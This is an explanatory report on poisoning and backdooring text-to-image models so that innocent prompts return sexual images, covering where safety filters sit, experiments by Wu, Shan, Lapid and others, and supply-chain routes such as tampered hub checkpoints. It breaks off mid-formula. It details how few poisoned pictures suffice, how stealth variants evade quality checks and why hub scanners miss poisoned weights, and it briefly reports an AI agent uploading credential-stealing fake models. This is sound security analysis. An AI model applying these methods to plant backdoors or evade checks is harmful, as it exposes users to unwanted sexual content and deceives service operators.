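# Poisoned text-to-image models that produce sexual images from innocent prompts, and the limits of safety filters

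## How does an image generator work, and where do its safety filters sit?

A text-to-image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Users of OpenAI's products alone create 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Most safety filters exist to stop users who try to get sexual images. A different problem arises when someone tampers with the model itself, so that an ordinary request, such as one for a photo of a cat, returns a sexual image the user never asked for. The way the model turns words into a picture determines how this can happen and which filters might catch it.

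### From prompt to picture

Research on this kind of tampering mostly concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture is left. Researchers usually test Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

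A prompt such as "a photo of a cat" goes first to a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion this is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image so that similar things have similar numbers. Every later step uses these numbers instead of the words.

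A second network, the denoiser, does the drawing. It begins with a grid of random values and cleans the grid up over many steps. The grid is a compressed stand-in for the picture, which is what "latent" means in the name of the method: at a compression factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and the computation gets much cheaper. The denoiser learns its job from captioned pictures. The trainer compresses a picture, adds a known amount of noise, and has the network guess the noise from the spoiled grid and the caption. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make this error small on average:

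$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2$$

Here ε is the noise that the trainer added, z_t is the noisy grid at step t, τ(y) is the embedding of the caption y, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. The formula does not depend on whether the caption matches the picture, so if a trainer pairs captions about cats with pictures of something else, the network will learn the false pairing just as it would learn a true one.

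The embedding steers the denoiser through a mechanism called cross-attention, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, set out as follows. Each position in the grid yields a query Q, and each token of the prompt yields a key K and a value V. The position then takes in a blend of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

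where d is the length of the lists. A patch of the grid where an ear is forming might draw heavily on the token "cat". The keys and values come from the embedding by way of learned weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change what "cat" contributes to the picture without touching a letter of the prompt.

When the last step is done, a decoder expands the grid into pixels in a single pass. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, the main study of innocent prompts that return unsafe pictures, write the whole route in one line. With the parts named by their function, it reads:

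$$\text{image} = \text{Decoder}(\text{Denoiser}(\text{noise}, \text{Encoder}(\text{prompt}), T \to 0))$$

The notation T → 0 stands for the countdown of denoising steps.

Newer systems use the same basic design with stronger components. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a model that uses a large language model as its text encoder and needs 20 denoising steps by default, or four in a faster version. A separate language model first rewrites vague requests into detailed ones, which the team calls standard practice. The text that reaches the encoder may therefore differ from what the user typed, so the text a safety filter checks depends on whether the filter runs before or after the rewriter.

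Some commercial systems differ more from the outline. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the chat model, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E 3. Wu and colleagues could test only Stable Diffusion models, because outsiders cannot freely fine-tune the closed ones. They expect their findings to carry over because closed diffusion models also turn text into embeddings that guide the picture. That is a reasonable guess for closed diffusion models, but a weaker one for a generator built into a chat model.

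### Other people's models

Training one of these models from scratch takes a lot of computing. *Lens* was designed to need less, but it still took 192,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two months on the 128 processors the team used. The team estimates that this is under a fifth of the computing used to train Z-Image, a comparable model. The team trained only the denoiser. It took the text encoder from one existing model and the decoder from another, and left both unchanged.

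Most firms that want to offer image generation start from somebody else's finished model. They download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model that others can run, from a platform such as Hugging Face. They may then fine-tune it, which means briefly continuing its training on a small set of new pictures and captions. DreamBooth, a well-known fine-tuning method, can teach a model what a particular pet dog looks like from a few photos, so that the model can draw that dog at the Acropolis. Other firms hire an outside company to do the training. Wu and colleagues point out that downloading a model and outsourcing its training both make the service dependent on whoever trained the model last.

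Poisoning exploits this by tampering with a model's training data or fine-tuning so that the model learns a behaviour its users do not want. NIST, the US standards institute, classes poisoning as a training-time attack and warns in a presentation that fine-tuning may be open to it too. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input, called the trigger, is present. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, and Li and colleagues list direct edits to the model's parameters as another way to do so.

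The meaning of "backdoor" is not quite settled. Wu and colleagues treat backdoor attacks as a special case of targeted poisoning, in which the user's prompt must contain an extra trigger that the attacker planted. In the broader sense, a model that produces a nude from the prompt "a photo of a cat" also has a backdoor, and the everyday phrase is its trigger. The broader sense is more useful here because the effect on the user is the same however the attacker added the behaviour.

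The trigger determines who gets the picture. Early backdoors in image models used odd tokens that hardly anyone would type by accident, so only someone who knew the token could set one off, and that person presumably wanted the result. Li and colleagues describe a shift since then towards natural sentences, which are much harder to detect. Someone who knows nothing about the backdoor may also type such a sentence innocently.

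### The user who asks and the user who receives

Most earlier work on unsafe images assumes a user who wants them and words a request to get past the filters, so that the model produces something it learned from unsavoury training data. Wu and colleagues call this passive exploitation, and contrast it with "proactive" generation, where an altered model produces an unsafe image in response to a harmless request. The adversary in passive exploitation is the user, and others are harmed only if the user shares the image. Proactive generation involves a third-party adversary, who may have altered the model months earlier. It harms both the user and the company running the service, which loses its users' trust over a model it did not know was altered.

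A poisoned model also changes the evidence available to a defender. People who try to generate forbidden images leave traces in the wording of their requests, and often in a string of failed attempts. Someone who asks for a cat and gets a sexual image leaves no such traces but, unlike them, has every reason to complain, so Wu and colleagues advise services to collect user reports.

### Four places for a safeguard

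Developers apply the first safeguard before they train the model, by running a classifier over the pictures in the training data and removing the sexual ones. *Lens* lists this as one of nine cleaning steps that left about 800 million images. The filter covers only the pictures and captions that the original developer gathered, so it cannot catch anything that someone adds later through fine-tuning.

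A prompt filter checks the request before the model makes an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one in which a language model compares each request with the company's policy and refuses those that break it. The filter can check the text of the request and, at most, any picture the user uploaded with it, so it would find nothing to refuse in a request for a photo of a cat.

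In concept erasure, a developer changes the model's weights so that it no longer produces a named kind of content, such as nudity. The method uses the weights and the name of the unwanted concept, but not the user's request or the resulting image.

The last filter is the image classifier, a model that judges a finished image and can block it before the user sees it. It examines the picture itself, regardless of the request or tampering that led to it. The classifier can be separate from the generator. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, for example, describes a stand-alone model derived from CLIP. A separate checker protects people only if whoever runs the generator also chooses to run the checker. In OpenAI's service, one monitor judges both the text and images that go into the generator and the picture that comes out.

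The prompt filter lets an innocent prompt through because the wording contains nothing sexual, and the data filter misses material added in later fine-tuning because it runs before the original training. Erasure may or may not remove a hidden link between a harmless phrase and a sexual picture. Of the four safeguards, only the image classifier checks the sexual image the model produces, so much of the protection depends on it.

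Published test results are little guide to how well the check on the finished picture would work on its own. OpenAI tested all its safeguards together, using prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, for one of the two models in the release, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of attempts, 10.4% ended in a safe picture, and 0.52% showed the user an unsafe picture. These are good results for users who ask for sexual images, but the 89.1% includes both refusals of the prompt and refusals of the finished picture, and the card doesn't separate the two. A harmless prompt to a poisoned model would not trigger the first kind of refusal.

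A blocked image gives a defender more information when the model is poisoned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Disciplined Diffusion* that filters usually block the output completely and notify the user. Such a refusal is routine when the user asked for a sexual image but strange when the user asked for a cat, so a company that logged refusals of innocent requests would have a reason to inspect its model.

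### What counts as unsafe

Researchers often sort unsafe images by whom they harm. Wu and colleagues define universally unsafe images as those "unsafe for the general public, not just for specific individuals or communities", with sexually explicit images as their standard example. They contrast these with hateful memes, which spread propaganda against a particular group. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker classifies Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that hate groups adopted, as safe. The harm in a meme depends on what the viewer knows, such as Pepe's history, whereas nudity is visible in the image itself. Wu and colleagues conclude that hateful memes are harder for checkers to detect, so they focused their study on memes. If they are right, sexual images are easier for an image classifier to detect.

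"Universally" is imprecise here. It refers to an assumed audience rather than the law, and many adults choose to look at nudity or see it in museums and medical textbooks without complaint. Much of what is wrong with the poisoned cat prompt's result is that the user asked for something else. A classifier that checks only the image can't detect that mismatch, so a service that allows adult content would show the image to someone who never wanted it.

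"Sexual images" also covers three kinds of material that require different evidence and tools. One is nudity or sexual activity involving adults who do not exist. Wu and colleagues tested this kind when they turned from memes to sexual content, with pictures of naked women as their target.

Intimate images of real people made without their consent can look exactly like other sexual images. They differ in who the person is and whether that person agreed, and neither fact is in the pixels. A nudity classifier may well block such an image, but only because it contains nudity, so a service that permits nudity needs another check. The problem grows as pictures become more lifelike. OpenAI lists more convincing sexual deepfakes of real people among the risks its newer model would pose without safeguards.

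Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, differs from both. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) notes that possessing it is a crime in most of the world, so ordinary researchers cannot gather examples to train or test a detector. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for material that nobody has catalogued before. Existing tools treat CSAM as a separate category. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference* shows separate scores for pornography and for CSAM, and OpenAI released a dedicated detector in November 2026, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. A good score on adult nudity is therefore not evidence that a filter recognises CSAM, and an experiment with pictures of naked women does not establish what a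 poisoned model would do with any other kind of sexual image.

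## Can poisoning make an innocent prompt produce sexual images?

Poisoning can do this, and has in at least one experiment. Wu and colleagues poisoned a copy of Stable Diffusion so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" returned pictures of naked women. They showed a few sample images but reported no measurements for this attack. Their measurements come from the same attack using hateful memes, so most claims about how reliably a sexual version would work, how much effort it would take or how noticeable it would be are inferred from the meme results.

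### The attack with memes

Wu and colleagues first posted the study in October 2023 and presented it in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference. They assume an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and has two goals. The "attack goal" is to make one chosen prompt return one chosen kind of picture. The "stealth goal" is to have every other prompt return what it should, because a company that notices something odd while testing a model won't deploy it, and the attack then won't reach any users.

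The attacker also picks the prompt, ideally one the intended victims are likely to type. The paper's example pairs the prompt "a photo of a kippah" (a Jewish head covering) with an antisemitic caricature. Wu's team left such pairings out of the experiments to limit misuse, and used cats and dogs instead.

They tested four memes: Pepe the Frog, the Happy Merchant (an antisemitic caricature), and two that go by the names Porky and Sheeeit. For each one they collected close variants from the message board 4chan, gave every picture the same false caption, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these pairs. Then they asked each poisoned model for 100 pictures of a cat and compared the results with the original meme:

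$$S(I, m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\big(E(x_k),\, E(m)\big)$$

Here x_k is one of the n generated pictures, m is the meme, and E is an encoder that turns a picture into an embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The encoder came from BLIP, a model that links pictures and text. A different encoder, CLIP, gave similar results.

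Twenty poisoned pictures were enough in every case, and five were enough in some. The Happy Merchant was the easiest meme to plant, with similarity reaching 77.31% after five pictures and peaking at 81.34%. Pepe the Frog reached only 52.85% after five. The samples changed gradually. With five frog pictures in the training set, the model still drew some realistic cats and some cartoon cats. With fifty, the cats' ears and whiskers had almost disappeared, and the frog's red lips dominated.

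A similarity of 81.34% is an average resemblance to the meme, not the share of pictures that showed it. Even quite unrelated pictures score high on this scale. An untampered model's cats and trucks score 60.49% against each other, which is more than the frog pictures scored after five poisoned examples. Wu and colleagues set no minimum score for a successful attack. They looked at samples alongside the scores but used no human raters.

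The effect held across model versions and small changes in wording. With the Happy Merchant as the target, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 scored 82.37%, 80.93% and 79.70%. Asking for "an image" or "a picture" of a cat, instead of the "photo" used in the poisoned captions, changed the score by less than two points. The backdoor therefore responds to something like the idea of a cat, and a user can trigger it without typing the attacker's exact phrase. However, all the prompts named a single subject. People often ask for several things at once, such as a cat on a red sofa, and the study did not test prompts like that.

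### Why so few pictures are enough

Twenty pictures is a tiny number compared with the hundreds of millions used to train an image generator. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains part of this difference. They designed their attack for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission. The attacker cannot access the training process and can only put pictures on the web, where a company may collect them.

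Their argument rests on what they call concept sparsity, meaning that even a huge training set has few pictures of any one thing. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images, and found that over 92% of the nouns in its captions each appear with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. Even "dog" appears with only about 0.1%. To corrupt the word "dog", an attacker therefore has to outweigh mainly the clean pictures of dogs and closely related animals, not the whole collection.

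Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 pictures to control what a model drew for a prompt when they only attached false captions. When they optimised the poisoned pictures, fewer than 100 were enough for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model. In one case, 50 had a high chance of making the model draw a cow when the prompt mentioned a car.

The attacker in the meme study has an easier job because they run the fine-tuning and choose its data, so there are no clean cat pictures to counteract the poisoned ones. The figure of 20 applies to an attacker who already controls the model. It can't be used to estimate how many mislabelled pictures on the open web would corrupt a company's next training run.

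Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Alignment Illusion* that poisoning with mismatched pictures and captions is hard to use in practice, because data filters are likely to notice the mismatch. Shan's team found the same weakness in the simple version of their own attack. The objection is sound for an attacker who has to slip pictures into somebody else's dataset, but much weaker for one who trains the model privately and publishes only the finished checkpoint, because the people who download it never see the captions.

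### Spillover

The basic attack met the first goal but not the second. To check the model's general performance, Wu and colleagues gave it 2,000 ordinary captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This measures how far the generated images differ, as a set, from the real ones, and lower is better. The clean model scored 40.404. After poisoning with 20 Happy Merchant pictures, it scored 91.853, a rise of 51.449 (their table gives 51.179, apparently a subtraction error). In one series, the FID rose from 46.80 with five poisoning pictures to 160.26 with fifty. An attacker who adds pictures to strengthen the effect therefore also damages the rest of the model, and a company could detect that damage by running this routine check.

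The same problem appeared with single prompts. A model poisoned on "cat" also drew the meme when asked for a dog, and, surprisingly, traces of the meme appeared even in pictures of airplanes and trucks. This is called "side effects" in the study and spillover here.

To explain it, the team asked how alike two prompts are from the model's point of view, and defined a measure called conceptual similarity. A clean model draws a set of pictures for each prompt, and the measure is the mean cosine similarity over every possible pair, taking one picture from each set:

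$$S(p, q) = \frac{1}{|I_p|\,|I_q|}\sum_{x \in I_p}\sum_{y \in I_q}\cos\big(E(x),\, E(y)\big)$$

For "cat" and "truck", the clean model generates 100 images of each. Comparing every cat image with every truck image gives 10,000 cosine similarities. Their mean, averaged over five repeats of the whole process, is 60.49%.

That score is near the bottom of the scale, which in practice ran from about 60% to about 87%. In the slides for their conference talk, Wu and colleagues gave slightly different values: 62.23% for trucks, 66.72% for airplanes and 74.57% for dogs. Cats compared with cats scored only 86.67%, because the model draws a different cat each time. Trucks presumably score as high as they do because both sets of images look like photographs of one object in the middle of the frame.

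Poisoning probably spreads to other prompts because all prompts share the same weights. Fine-tuning on false cat captions adjusts the weights until the embedding of "a photo of a cat" leads to the meme. The same weights also process "a photo of a dog", and nothing in the poisoned data limits the change to cat prompts, so prompts that the model already handles in similar ways change too. The results fit this explanation, since for both target prompts and all four memes, the pictures looked less like the meme as conceptual similarity to the target prompt fell.

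The paper calls this a "root cause", which is a little strong, because the ordering rests on three untargeted prompts. The paper also measures the raw resemblance between the pictures and the meme, without accounting for how much the clean model's pictures already resembled it. Pictures of dogs may well score closer to a cartoon face than pictures of trucks even before poisoning, because dogs have faces. The meme features visible in the airplanes and trucks are good evidence that spillover happens, but it is less certain how closely spillover tracks conceptual similarity.

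Shan and colleagues saw much the same thing at about the same time and called it "bleed-through". Poisoning the phrase "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures for "dragon" and for Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter. This helps artists who want to discourage scraping, because users can't avoid the damage by choosing a different word, but it also makes a backdoor harder to hide. The damage can accumulate too, and after about 250 separate attacks on different prompts, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer draw anything meaningful.

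However, spillover to other prompts is not a dependable warning sign, because an attacker can limit it. Wu and colleagues also built a stealthier variant of the attack that does this, and it brought the FID back down to 49.375 while the cat prompt still returned the meme.

### Damage that averages hide

Even without such a variant, an average over thousands of unrelated captions can miss damage that is concentrated in one place. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, went looking for it. They took an existing attack on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, in which an odd token in the prompt makes the picture black and white. Then they tested prompts that did not contain the token. For each prompt x they measured how far the backdoor had moved its embedding:

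$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

A score of 0 means the embedding still points in the same direction as before. They call the movement semantic drift.

The test used 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures in varied wording, and 120 matching prompts that did not. Average drift was 9.43 times as large in the black-and-white group. It affected the pictures too. A user who asked for "a black and white photo of a cat", with no trigger in the prompt, could get a colour photo. In earlier tests of this attack, the general score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only slightly, from about 0.30 to 0.28. Among the black-and-white prompts, the drop reached about a third.

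Not every backdoor behaved this way. The drift ratio was 3.17 for one that produced blurry pictures and only 1.50 for one that produced dogs. For the dog backdoor, Chen and Zhu found no significant difference between related and unrelated prompts in how well the pictures matched (p = 0.83). They argue that it still worsened results for the worst-affected dog prompts, but the evidence is slight. At the worst 5% of prompts, the dog group lost a bit more than the unrelated group, but at the worst 1% it lost a bit less. A lighter form of tampering, which trains only the embedding of a single new token in the encoder, caused little drift.

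Semantic drift mainly affects people who ask for the attacker's chosen output, because they get a worse version of it. This differs from the spillover in the meme study, where the meme leaked into prompts close to the trigger and people who wanted a dog got the attacker's picture. If a sexual backdoor caused semantic drift, it would mostly spoil requests for sexual pictures, and a service that refuses those requests might never notice. This is a guess, since the drift study covers only tampering with the text encoder, and nudity isn't clearly a style, like black and white, or an object, like a dog.

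### The test with sexual content

Wu and colleagues ran the stealthier attack once for the nudity test, again with the cat prompt. An appendix shows randomly selected outputs in which the poisoned model generates nudity from that prompt. The model still drew a dog when prompted for one.

This is enough to show that poisoning can make an innocent prompt produce sexual images. The developers of Stable Diffusion v2, the study's main model, had screened its training images with a detector for sexual content, but that did not prevent the attack, which needed only 20 pictures under the study's default settings. In the meme tests with five poisoned pictures, Pepe the Frog scored 84.86% when the prompt was for a cartoon frog and 49.32% when it was for a dog, so the attack works better when the prompt and the picture have something in common. A cat and a naked woman have very little in common, so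 this pairing was not an especially easy one.

The test includes no success rate, classifier result or human rating. Choosing the samples at random is better than picking the best ones, and a behaviour that appears in a small random sample is probably not rare. But a small sample can't distinguish "usually" from "always". If a model returned nudity 60% of the time, there would be about a one in eight chance that four random samples all showed it. The difference matters to a company because a prompt that fails every time will bring complaints within hours, while one that fails occasionally may pass a tester who tries it twice.

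Several other things remain unmeasured:

- whether Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, or any other image classifier, would have blocked the pictures
- how explicit the pictures were, beyond nudity
- how much the FID rose for this target
- whether prompts other than the one for a dog stayed clean
- whether any other innocent prompt would work as well

The meme results can't fill these gaps. The similarity score works for a meme because there is one original picture to compare with. Nudity is a category with no single original, so measuring it takes a classifier or a person. Results also varied widely between memes, with scores of 77.31% and 52.85% after five pictures. The team attributes this to the model learning some visual features more easily than others. Nudity could fall at either end of that range.

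Finding out would have taken little work. The meme tests already used 100 pictures per prompt, and a nudity detector could have sorted that many in seconds.

### Later measurements

Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, come closest to providing the missing number. They attacked ControlNet, an add-on that lets a user steer Stable Diffusion with a picture, such as an outline sketch, as well as a prompt. People share ControlNets on the same platforms as full models, and Hugging Face hosted more than 1,100 of them at the time. Lapid and Dubin poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of a training set of 1,000 images, so that a small logo in the steering picture would make the system return a sexual image whatever the text prompt said. The prompts were bland, like "a person" or "an object".

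This time, an output counted as a success if a classifier gave it more than a 70% probability of being sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" and it closely resembled a reference picture. Success rates ranged from 64% to 100% across two versions of Stable Diffusion and two image collections, but did not rise steadily with the amount of poison. For pictures of faces in Stable Diffusion v2, the rate was 98% with 1% poison, 74% with 5% and 92% with 10%. Each test used 100 images, so sampling chance could move a result by about nine points but not by 24, and luck in the training run seems to matter too. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of over 90% with 1% poison, but this is true of only two of the four combinations of model and image collection.

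These figures are good evidence that poisoning can firmly link sexual output to a harmless cue, but they don't establish the cat case, for two reasons. First, the cue is a logo that someone must add to the steering picture, so a user who types an ordinary prompt and uploads an ordinary sketch gets an ordinary result. Second, the poisoned examples all had the same sexual image as their target, which is easier for a model to learn than nudity in general.

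The count also depends on a single classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. *VisualErase* (2026), a study of how to remove nudity from image models, reports that NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, flagged 36 of 118 test cases, while a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none. NudeNet had flagged armour, bare male chests, blurred patches and puppets. Those pictures came from models that the researchers had altered to stop them drawing nudity, so borderline images were probably more common than they would be in a poisoned model that draws nudes. Lapid and Dubin's second condition also gave some protection against such errors, since a suit of armour would not resemble the reference picture. Still, anyone who repeats the cat test with a classifier should use at least two, or have people check a sample.

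Duan and colleagues used everyday phrases as triggers and poisoned newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, but none of their targets was sexual. They attacked a later stage of training, in which developers show people two pictures for the same prompt and tune the model towards the ones people prefer. By corrupting 2% of those comparisons, they made "CEO" produce bald men, "cat" produce anime drawings and "traffic accident" produce blood. Their best success rate was 96.88%, measured by having three AI models vote on whether each picture contained the target.

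Of their six targets, blood is the closest to unsafe content, and it is plausible in a picture of a traffic accident. The training method gives reason to doubt that it could make a prompt for a cat produce a nude. In one of its two forms, the model draws pictures during training and gets a higher reward for those containing the attacker's target, so if it never draws a nude for "cat", there is nothing to reward. The other form avoids this problem by learning from ready-made pictures, but the change still has to stay within what the model could plausibly draw. Duan's team also found that clean preference training gradually weakened a backdoor planted earlier by ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the poisoned memes mostly survived a short round of fine-tuning on unrelated pictures.

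### Sexual training images with honest captions

If 20 pictures can do this, it is natural to worry about the sexual images that sit in nearly every large training set by accident. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested that directly. They trained the same model from scratch several times and varied only the data. Unsafe images, a label that covered violence, weapons and hate as well as nudity and sex, made up between 0% and 9.6% of the total. They then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, written to draw out unsafe pictures. With about 8 million training images, the share of outputs that a safety classifier judged unsafe was as follows:

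| Unsafe share of training images | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Adding unsafe images to the training set made the model more likely to produce unsafe images when prompted for them, but made no measurable difference to its output from safe prompts. Even at the highest level, when the training set contained 829,000 unsafe entries, many of them duplicates, safe prompts still produced safe images.

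Compared with the cat experiment, this result suggests that the false captions cause the harm. A model trained on unsafe pictures with accurate captions learns to draw them when someone asks for them, while false captions teach it to draw them for innocent prompts. The comparison is rough, since one team trained a model from scratch on millions of images and the other briefly fine-tuned a finished model on almost entirely poisoned data. But the difference in numbers is so large that the amount of unsafe material can hardly explain the harm.

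Friedrich and colleagues also found that, of the nine categories of unsafe content, nudity and sexual content depended most on the share of unsafe training images. They suggest that a model needs to have seen such things to draw them, and a poisoner supplies those examples. Fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised their cleanest model's rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%, on a set of prompts that was nine-tenths adversarial. More unsafe output after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that someone has tampered with the data.

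The low rate on safe prompts would not rule out tampering either. Each safe prompt produced one picture, so if one of the 1,000 prompts had reliably triggered a backdoor, the unsafe rate would have risen by 0.1 percentage points. The models in the table differ by more than that because of chance and classifier error.

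## How could a poisoned model reach the public?

A poisoned model can harm people only once it runs in a service they use. An attacker could get it there by publishing mislabelled pictures and waiting for a developer to collect them, working as the contractor who does the fine-tuning, uploading a tampered checkpoint to a model hub such as Hugging Face, or altering the code that runs the model. Each route requires a different kind of access, and different people have a chance to notice the attack.

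| Route | What the attacker needs | Who could notice, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pictures on the web | Somewhere to publish them, and a developer who collects them | The developer, while cleaning the data or testing the new model |
| Dishonest contractor | A client's trust and full control of the fine-tuning | The client, when testing the delivered model |
| Tampered checkpoint on a hub | An account, an altered model and people willing to download it | The company that downloads it, when testing it before launch |
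| Tampered model code | A way to get altered code onto the machine that runs the model | Anyone who reads the code before running it, or a monitor while the model is in use |

If all of these people miss the tampering, the first person to find out is a user.

### Mislabelled pictures on the web

Publishing pictures takes no special access, but it gives the attacker the least control. They can't choose which company collects the pictures, or how many correctly captioned pictures of cats go into the same training run. A small number of poisoned pictures can still be enough, as Shan and colleagues found with cows and cars. But a sexual picture has to get past the developer's filter for sexual content as well as any check for mismatched captions, while a cartoon frog captioned "cat" only has to get past the caption check.

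The developer can catch the problem while cleaning the data or testing the finished model. After that, the problem is much harder to catch, because people who receive the model don't receive its training data. An attack that got this far could also spread widely, because any model trained on the same data might learn the false pairing and pass it on to the services built on it.

### A dishonest contractor

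The attack by Wu and colleagues requires full control of the fine-tuning, which a contractor has. The training data is filtered only if the contractor chooses to filter it. The client's main chance to notice the poisoning is on delivery, when it can generate a batch of pictures, look through them and calculate the FID. Wu's team designed the stealthier version of their attack to pass that kind of test.

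A client that hires a firm to fine-tune a model knows who did the work. A firm that plants a backdoor could be sued and lose its other customers, while someone who uploads a poisoned model to a hub from a throwaway account risks very little. Sabotage by an established firm therefore seems unlikely, though one employee with access to the training data could do it without the firm's knowledge. A careful client could ask for the data, inspect it and run the fine-tuning itself.

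### A tampered checkpoint on a hub

The best-known example of this route is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration with a language model. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how their company, Mithril Security, altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions as before. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face from an account called "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the research group's name.

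They then compared the two models on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is a weak test of stealth, since ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon landing. But most standard tests would also have missed the backdoor, because a test can reveal one like this only if it happens to include the right question. Similarly, a test of an image model has to include the right prompt.

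Wu and colleagues cite the episode as a "real-world incident", which makes it sound more serious than it was. People downloaded the model just over 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh told Vice that most of them probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. The model's page said it was for research and not from the real EleutherAI, but didn't mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done.

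PoisonGPT is good evidence that a hub will accept a model with a hidden behaviour, but not that a business would adopt one. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account, so an impostor has to rely on users mistyping the name or build a reputation from nothing. Huynh and Hardouin imagine a well-funded attacker pushing a poisoned model to the top of a public ranking. That would give the model a reputation, but it would cost far more than editing one fact.

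Mithril Security sees the underlying problem as provenance, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which data and methods produced them. Publishing the data and code doesn't fully solve this, since random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce exactly the same weights, and retraining a large model often costs too much anyway. A client who retrained a model to check a contractor's work would face the same difficulty. Mithril Security was about to launch a product that certifies where a model comes from, and Hugging Face described the stunt as partly an advertisement. But Hugging Face agreed about provenance and conceded that current ways of examining models can miss "critical aspects of model behavior".

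### What hubs scan for

Hugging Face runs every file through ClamAV, an antivirus program, each time someone commits a change, and warns users if it finds an unsafe file, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. The documentation also lists a scan for secrets, such as passwords left in a file by mistake, and one for pickle files. Pickle is a format for saving models, and a pickle file can run hidden code when someone opens it.

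Outside firms add their own scanners. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that the one from JFrog, a software security company, analyses any code in a model file to see whether it could do harm. Protect AI's scanner looks for known ways of abusing file formats. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also displayed results from the malware-checking service VirusTotal. VirusTotal's announcement (2025) listed data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the risks of shared models, but the tools it described look for dangerous code and file formats.

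None of these checks, as described, involves prompting an image model and looking at the picture. A poisoned checkpoint can pass them all because it contains no malware. Its weights are numbers like those of any other model, and loading them does not harm the computer.

The scans are not perfect even at finding malware. In November 2026, Düzgün reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for taking over Windows computers at the end of language-model files. The attacker only later altered the template that the software applies to each prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. A company that inspected such a model only on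 the day of its release would have missed that change. Hugging Face has since blocked all five models, as Dobler reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026).

A few days before Düzgün's report, JFrog found an AI agent uploading fake models that stole login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one of these models drew no warning even though it contained no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

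There are no known confirmed cases of anyone releasing an image model poisoned to produce sexual pictures. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since malware scans would not detect such a model and a user who encountered one might mistake its behavior for an ordinary fault. The lack of cases may also partly reflect a weak motive, because an unwanted nude mostly embarrasses the company that served it, whereas stolen passwords are worth money.

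### A backdoor in the model's code

A model needs code as well as weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) tests what happens when an attacker alters the code. It assumes that the attacker provides the model or gains access to it before release. The attacker doesn't poison data or do any training, and never sees the victim's prompts, data or servers. The defender is a company that downloads the model, runs standard tests and does an ordinary inspection of the files.

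The attack adds a small calculation to the text encoder:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) + T(x)\,s$$

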